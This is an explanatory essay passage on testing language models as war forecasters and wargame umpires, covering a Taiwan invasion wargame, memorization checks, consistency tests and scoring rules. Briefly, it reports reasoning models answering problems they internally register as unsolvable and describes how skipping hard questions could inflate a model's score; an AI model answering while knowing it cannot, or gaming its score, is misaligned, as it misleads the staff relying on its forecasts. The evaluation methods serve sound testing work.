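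WARBENCH doesn't test models on new kinds of war either. Its only sources with dates are a database of countries' military strength up to 2020 and a database of conflicts up to 2023. Li and colleagues don't list the models' training cutoffs, but DeepSeek-V3.2's training text runs to about the end of 2024. The leading models' training text probably covered most of these conflicts, though not necessarily each battle.

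One plan in the paper shows how advice can depend on a bad prediction. The scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, Chad's capital. Rebels hold a tall building next to a crowded maternity hospital, and a dust storm has cut visibility to less than 1.5 kilometers. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed broadcasting a false order on the rebels' radio, warning of a helicopter attack. It predicted that its plan would make the rebels argue and shoot at each other, letting the government's tanks through. But according to the same plan, the storm had grounded the helicopters. The rebels could see the storm too, so they had reason to doubt the warning.

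### Who decides the battle?

The US Army War College has used language models to assist human umpires in a student wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Its account of the exercise traces the method to nineteenth-century Prussia. The first Prussian wargames relied on burdensome rules, and a later version let umpires decide from experience. Critics then complained that nobody knew how to do this properly. The college hoped that language models would make umpiring easier.

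The game took three days. The first day covered a six-month crisis, the second covered two months of the invasion, and the third covered 72 hours of fighting. After each turn, the faculty gave the model both teams' written plans, and it identified where they clashed and recommended an outcome. The faculty hadn't told it how to judge the plans, so it used its own criteria, such as how each team balanced risk against decisiveness. It also produced a timeline of events and the intelligence reports that the students received.

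When the plans led to large-scale combat, the faculty decided the outcome and the model estimated the losses. In one turn, the southern landing on Taiwan failed, and the model estimated that two amphibious brigades had lost about 70% of their strength. This division of work was sensible because the faculty kept the hardest prediction, but a figure like 70% can make their judgment look more exact than it was. The model's other work could also affect the battle indirectly, since a six-month timeline influences where the ships and troops are when fighting begins.

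The faculty corrected invented details in the model's reports and changed some outcomes for teaching purposes, for example to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. The college judged the exercise a success because students could concentrate on planning instead of the rules. That is a good reason to use a model in teaching, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict whether a landing would succeed.

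### Exploring instead of predicting

One reply to all these doubts is that a wargame doesn't have to predict anything. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, describe serious wargames as a way to explore the implications of decisions. Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that professional games investigate processes more than results, and that the ending may matter less than what happens along the way. She is defending games between people, and doubts that models can replace human players, who hold grudges and forget things. But the reply also applies to games played by models, which may be useful even if most are unrealistic, as long as one in fifty shows a military staff a danger it had overlooked.

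This is a good reply as long as nobody treats the share of games with some outcome as its probability. The reply also depends on the models producing enough variety. If a model would come up with the enemy's real plan in 2% of games, the plan would appear at least once in 100 independent games about 87% of the time. If the model would never come up with the plan, running more games won't help. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, so running more of those games would not have produced an alternative to the invasion.

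Such a failure of strategic imagination is especially serious for a new kind of war, and a game's rules or umpire can cause it as well as its players. Payne's players, for example, could choose only from his 30 actions. Panda and Reddie suggest that models could help umpires judge whether an unusual move is plausible. A model could certainly flag an impossible move, such as a ship crossing an ocean overnight. But if its judgments are based on past wars, it may also reject the moves that would make the next war different. If the umpire in the invented strait had ruled early on that cheap drones can't stop a convoy, the players would have stopped trying them, and the game would have covered only the familiar kind of battle.

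A staff that wants to base policy on such games could first write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders could audit it if it included every ruling by the umpire and showed how the results changed with other models, goals and languages. It should also list the moves that players proposed and the umpire rejected. People with different backgrounds could look for moves that nobody proposed, since an audit can't list those.

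The staff can also make the game depend less on the umpire by playing on from both outcomes when nobody knows whether the drones would stop the convoy. This takes twice as long with human players, but with models it takes little extra effort. The staff could then find out which preparations would help in both cases, though it still would not know how likely the convoy is to get through.

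## How should such forecasts be tested before anyone relies on them?

A navy deciding whether to act on the model's forecast of 0.2 for the invented strait will learn very little about the model's reliability from that one convoy. It needs the model's forecasts for many crises, collected in a way that keeps memorized outcomes, leaked information and lucky guesses from being mistaken for skill.

### Sealing the forecasts

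The navy's staff should write each question before the event, with a deadline and a rule for what counts as a yes. They should also decide in advance which version of the model to use, what instructions and news to give it, and how many times to ask each question. Otherwise someone can run the model 20 times and later keep the run that did best. Collecting forecasts before the outcome also avoids the leaks described earlier, such as those from updated web pages and unreliable training cutoffs.

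Military staffs have good reasons not to publish their forecasts, but they can still prove later what they predicted. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a method that uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The forecaster adds a long random number to the forecast, runs both through the function and publishes the resulting string of characters. The random number prevents an enemy from finding the forecast by trying every probability from 0% to 100%. After the deadline, the forecaster reveals the forecast and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the forecast hasn't changed. A dishonest staff could still publish strings for ten different forecasts and reveal only the best one, so an outside body should count the strings and insist on seeing the forecast behind each.

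### Grading novelty first

Before anyone sees a forecast, at least two people should separately judge how new each question is: a new instance, a new combination, a change in causes, or a battle that may never happen. If they wait until the outcome is known, they may be tempted to call every miss unprecedented. The staff can then score each degree of novelty separately to see whether the model gets worse as novelty increases.

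The staff should also score events that happened separately from events that didn't. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on how five real events developed. On a 100-point scale where always answering 50% scores 50, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 on developments that never happened but 46.4 on those that did. A test in which few of the developments happened would have made the model look much better. One of the five events was a conflict between the United States and Iran, and all six models got their lowest probability scores on it.

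### Four competitors

A model's score means little until it is compared with the scores of other forecasts of the same events. The simplest such forecast gives every event the same probability, a base rate. On the later Polymarket questions that Li, Li and Cong used, that would have scored about 0.216, not much worse than the four Claude models' 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). The staff should choose its base rate before the test and write down which past battles it counted to get it.

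A model can answer questions about a subject well and still forecast less accurately than a crude rule. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances that came after their training cutoffs. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from several options 79.2% of the time, but it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time. Always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. Anyone who graded only the model's explanations could therefore badly overrate its forecasts.

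The second comparison is with the market price, if a market exists, recorded when the model makes its forecast. The staff should report results separately for questions where the market price was near 0% or 100% and for the rest. In *TimeSeek* (2026), models came closest to matching the market when its price was near 50%.

The third is a panel of experts who get the same information and deadline as the model and answer separately. The fourth is a simple combat model, whose output the staff has to turn into a probability. In the earlier Lanchester example, the navy wins if a warship is more than 25 times as effective as a drone boat. If the staff thinks every ratio from 10 to 50 is equally likely, the navy has a 62.5% chance of winning. The navy could win and still lose a merchant ship, so the chance that the convoy loses none should be lower.

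A language model that scores worse than these competitors may still be useful. Suppose the experts always say 50%. The model says 90% half the time and 10% the other half, but events it gives 90% happen only 60% of the time, and events it gives 10% happen 40% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.33, much worse than the experts' 0.25. But moving the experts' forecast a quarter of the way towards the model's gives a score of 0.24, which is better than either.

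In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) found the same effect in a backtest of 4,974 questions, some of them about political violence. The best single model's Brier score was about 25% higher (worse) than that of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining the models with those forecasts still improved on them by 3.35%. The benefit fell by about half when the models saw the existing forecast before making their own, so the staff should get the model's forecast before showing it any others.

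Past cases are needed to decide how much weight to give the model's forecast. When fewer than 150 questions have resolved, Tiwari and colleagues' system gives the models no weight and returns the existing forecast. Nobody has records of 150 battles of a new kind, so the staff would have to use a weight estimated from more ordinary questions and hope that it still applies.

### A paired test for memory

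Live results come in slowly, so the staff will also want to test the model on past wars, where a good score may come from memory. They can estimate how much memory contributes by asking about every event twice, once with the real names and dates and once with those details disguised. They should do this for events from before and after the model's training cutoff. The Brier scores in this table are invented.

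| | Disguised | Named | Gain from naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the cutoff | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Events after the cutoff | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Memory of the outcomes can't explain the gain of 0.03 after the cutoff, because the model never read about them. That gain presumably comes from legitimate knowledge, such as how well a country trains its sailors. If names bring the same legitimate benefit before the cutoff, memory accounts for the rest of the earlier gain:

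(0.22 − 0.12) − (0.23 − 0.20) = 0.07.

Without memory, the model would therefore have scored about 0.19 on the earlier named events, close to its 0.20 on the later ones.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't recognize the disguised events. If it recognizes some of them, memory improves those scores too, and 0.07 is too low. Wang and colleagues had three models try to identify each disguised event. They rejected the event if a model identified it with high confidence, and disguised it further if a model could name only the kind of event. Such precautions may not be enough. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026), hiding a chemical property's name and rescaling its values suppressed much, but not all, of what models had memorized.

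It also assumes that, apart from memory, names help equally before and after the cutoff. They may help more with earlier events, because the training data contains more about the background to them. If names therefore add 0.05 before the cutoff instead of 0.03, memory accounts for only 0.05 of the gain. Choosing events from the few months on either side of the cutoff would reduce this problem but leave fewer events to test.

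Names can even make a model's predictions worse. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge news headlines about companies. Within the period covered by its training data, trading on its answers earned more when the company names in the headlines were replaced. The paper concludes that GPT-3.5's general knowledge of the companies distracted it from the news. Similarly, a model that reads "United States Navy" might expect a victory regardless of the information about the drones in the briefing.

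A lower score on disguised events isn't enough to prove that a model was relying on memory. In *ALIAS* (2026), renaming the parts of formal software descriptions cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 28.3% to 18.2%, but most of the drop came from a flaw in the grading, which expected certain names that the task never mentioned. The test includes events from after the model's training cutoff, which the model can't remember, to measure such side effects of the disguise.

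If too few events have happened since a model's cutoff, testers can use a model with an earlier one. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked Qwen3-14B whether 2,554 claims were true, with and without the names in them. One claim was that the rapper Kanye West was running for president in 2020. Qwen rated this as certainly true with the names and certainly false without them. Across all the claims, removing the names cut the share of true claims that Qwen accepted from 42% to 13%. Its accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and it rejected more of those.

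For comparison, Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims. Hiding the names raised the share of true claims it accepted from 39% to 69%. The difference between this change and Qwen's is 58 percentage points, twice Qwen's whole drop of 29 points, so memory can't explain all of it. GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model, and hiding the names made it more likely to call any claim true. Lu and Setiawan therefore compared true claims with false ones. Qwen's average confidence that a claim was true fell by 0.28 for true claims and 0.09 for false ones. The difference of 0.19 is better evidence of memory, because a general shift towards answering "false" should affect both about equally. In a test on wars, the comparison model should be as similar as possible to the one under test.

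Memory may also matter little. When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the models' average score for probabilities rose by only 1.0 point out of 100. But they don't report the gain separately for events before and after each model's cutoff, so a benefit from memory and harm from distraction could have canceled each other out.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

Some tests don't need a known outcome. If the model gives a 50% chance that the navy sails this month and a 20% chance that the convoy gets through if it sails, the chance of both must be 10%. If the model gives 25% when asked for that chance separately, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The staff should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model with its earlier answers in the conversation can adjust the new one to match.

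In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten such rules into automatic tests. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and rewording a question must not change the answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the test on opposites in 58% of cases taken from forecasting sites. A failure meant an error at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The researchers measured seriousness by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. By this measure, giving 89% and 1% is more than five times as serious as giving 50% and 60%, although both totals are wrong by 10 points. This measure suits forecasts of war, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a lot.

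Models that did better on some of these consistency tests also forecast better. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that test is a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. Stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting, which explains part of the correlation.

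A model can pass these tests without being accurate. One that always answers 50% passes the tests on opposites and rewording. It fails the conditional test, because a 50% chance of one event, and a 50% chance of a second if the first happens, imply a 25% chance of both. A forecaster who believes that drones never hit anything could pass all ten tests and still be wrong about the war. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to follow certain rules more closely, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. The staff can use these tests to find forecasts that must be wrong, but not to show that the rest are right.

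### Changing one fact

The staff can also change one decisive fact in the briefing and see whether the forecast moves in a sensible direction. If the escorts can stop 200 drones, raising the defender's stock from 150 to 600 should sharply reduce the convoy's chances. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the admiral's name, should make no difference. This test would flag results like the one in the 1914 simulation described earlier, where tripling the size of the French army made France no more willing to declare war.

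Testing whether a model's forecasts account for how a new weapon works requires changing two conditions at once. Suppose the staff varies how the drones find their targets and how many jammers the navy has. The table shows invented examples of forecasts that would make sense.

| | Few jammers | Many jammers |
|---|---|---|
| Drones need a radio link | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Drones steer themselves | 0.2 | 0.2 |

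A model that follows precedent would raise its forecast in both rows, because jamming works in most of the accounts in its training data. Before they see any forecasts, experts should write down which way they expect each change to move the forecast, and drop the changes they disagree on.

A forecast can change sensibly and still give the wrong probability. When the defender gets more drones, one model's forecast may drop from 0.9 to 0.7 and another's from 0.3 to 0.1. Both changes are sensible, but the forecasts support opposite decisions. If the weapon is really new, the experts may also be wrong about which direction the forecast should move.

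### How many questions are enough?

To compare two forecasters, the staff subtracts one's Brier score from the other's on each question and averages the differences. If s is the standard deviation of those differences and d is the true average difference, the number of independent questions it needs is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With s = 0.20 and d = 0.03, n is about 350.

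A standard deviation of 0.20 is a reasonable guess. A formula from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gives exactly that value for the difference in scores between two forecasters who disagree by 20 percentage points on a question with an even chance of yes. The margins of error that Li, Li and Cong report for pairs of models imply values between about 0.13 and 0.21, which would require between 150 and 385 questions. If the paired differences in the invented memory test also had a standard deviation of 0.20, the test would need about 130 events on each side of the cutoff to detect its effect of 0.07.

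All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same war aren't. If any two of them have a correlation of r, then m questions carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 42 questions about one war, the number used in the study of the Iran war, with a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 42/13.3, or about three. More questions about the same war hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. To get the equivalent of 350 independent questions, the staff would need 42 questions on each of about 110 wars. It could detect a much larger difference of 0.10 with about ten wars.

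*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a test can be badly misleading if its margin of error ignores how many sources the problems came from. A model's score on 100 math problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.24 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The usual margin of error was no wider with ten templates, so the 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

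Testers can correct the margin of error by treating each event as a unit, as *Forecast-Dojo* did with its 230 events. But this doesn't work for a single war, because testers can't tell from one war how much wars differ. Qiu instead takes the correlation from earlier tests. For wars, the staff would have to assume that the correlation is the same in the next war as in the earlier ones. The staff would usually learn more from three questions on each of 50 crises than from 150 questions on one.

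### When should a model decline to answer?

A model shouldn't withhold a forecast just because a battle is hard to predict, since a probability already expresses uncertainty. If the question is too vague to score, the model should output a request for a clearer one instead of a forecast. If the forecast depends heavily on one unknown fact, the output should include a range and identify the fact. For example, a convoy might have an 80% chance of success if the defender has fewer than 200 drones and a 10% chance if it has more. A commander who has to decide today still needs one number, which is 45% if the two cases are equally likely.

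The scoring should not reward a model for skipping hard questions. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on 80 familiar questions and 0.40 on 20 new ones, where lower is better, for an average of 0.16. If it skips the new ones, its average improves to 0.10, although the staff get fewer forecasts. A fairer rule gives the model the base rate's score on every question it skips. If the base rate scores 0.25 on the new questions, the model's average is 0.13. Skipping a question then helps the model only when the base rate would have scored better, and in those cases the staff should use the base rate instead.

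*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested whether 20 models would decline to answer questions that have no answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at this, on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states often indicate that a problem has no solution, but the models answer it anyway. The models tested in these studies are now old.

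A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), asked 14 models several kinds of questions they shouldn't have been able to answer. Four Claude models scored highest. Models that recognized the limits of their own knowledge were not detectably better at noticing that a document lacked the requested value. A forecaster needs both abilities, because a briefing on a new war will have gaps.

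None of this shows that a model can tell when a new weapon has changed how battles work. Some of the questions have answers that nobody can know yet, and a model should say so, but a model that refused to predict anything would also do well on those questions and be useless to a military staff. A more direct test is to have the model grade each question's novelty, compare its grades with the human ones, and check whether its forecasts move closer to the base rate as novelty increases. Tiwari and colleagues also found that a model's past record is a better guide to when it helps than its stated confidence, but no such record exists for a new kind of war.

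### Battles that nobody fights

Forecasts can be scored only for battles that take place, and those battles are not a fair sample. Suppose the navy sails only when the model gives the convoy at least a 50% chance. The navy can then test forecasts that are too optimistic, but those that are too pessimistic keep the ships in port and are never scored. After ten years, it might have corrected the model's optimism without discovering its pessimism. The navy could avoid this by sometimes sailing at random, but it would be unlikely to risk anything more valuable than a few unmanned boats.

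The staff can still test parts of the forecast. A trial can show how many drones a warship shoots down, and spies may later find out how many the defender had. But no trial can show how the defender would have used its drones against a real convoy or whether its commanders would have given up after their first losses.
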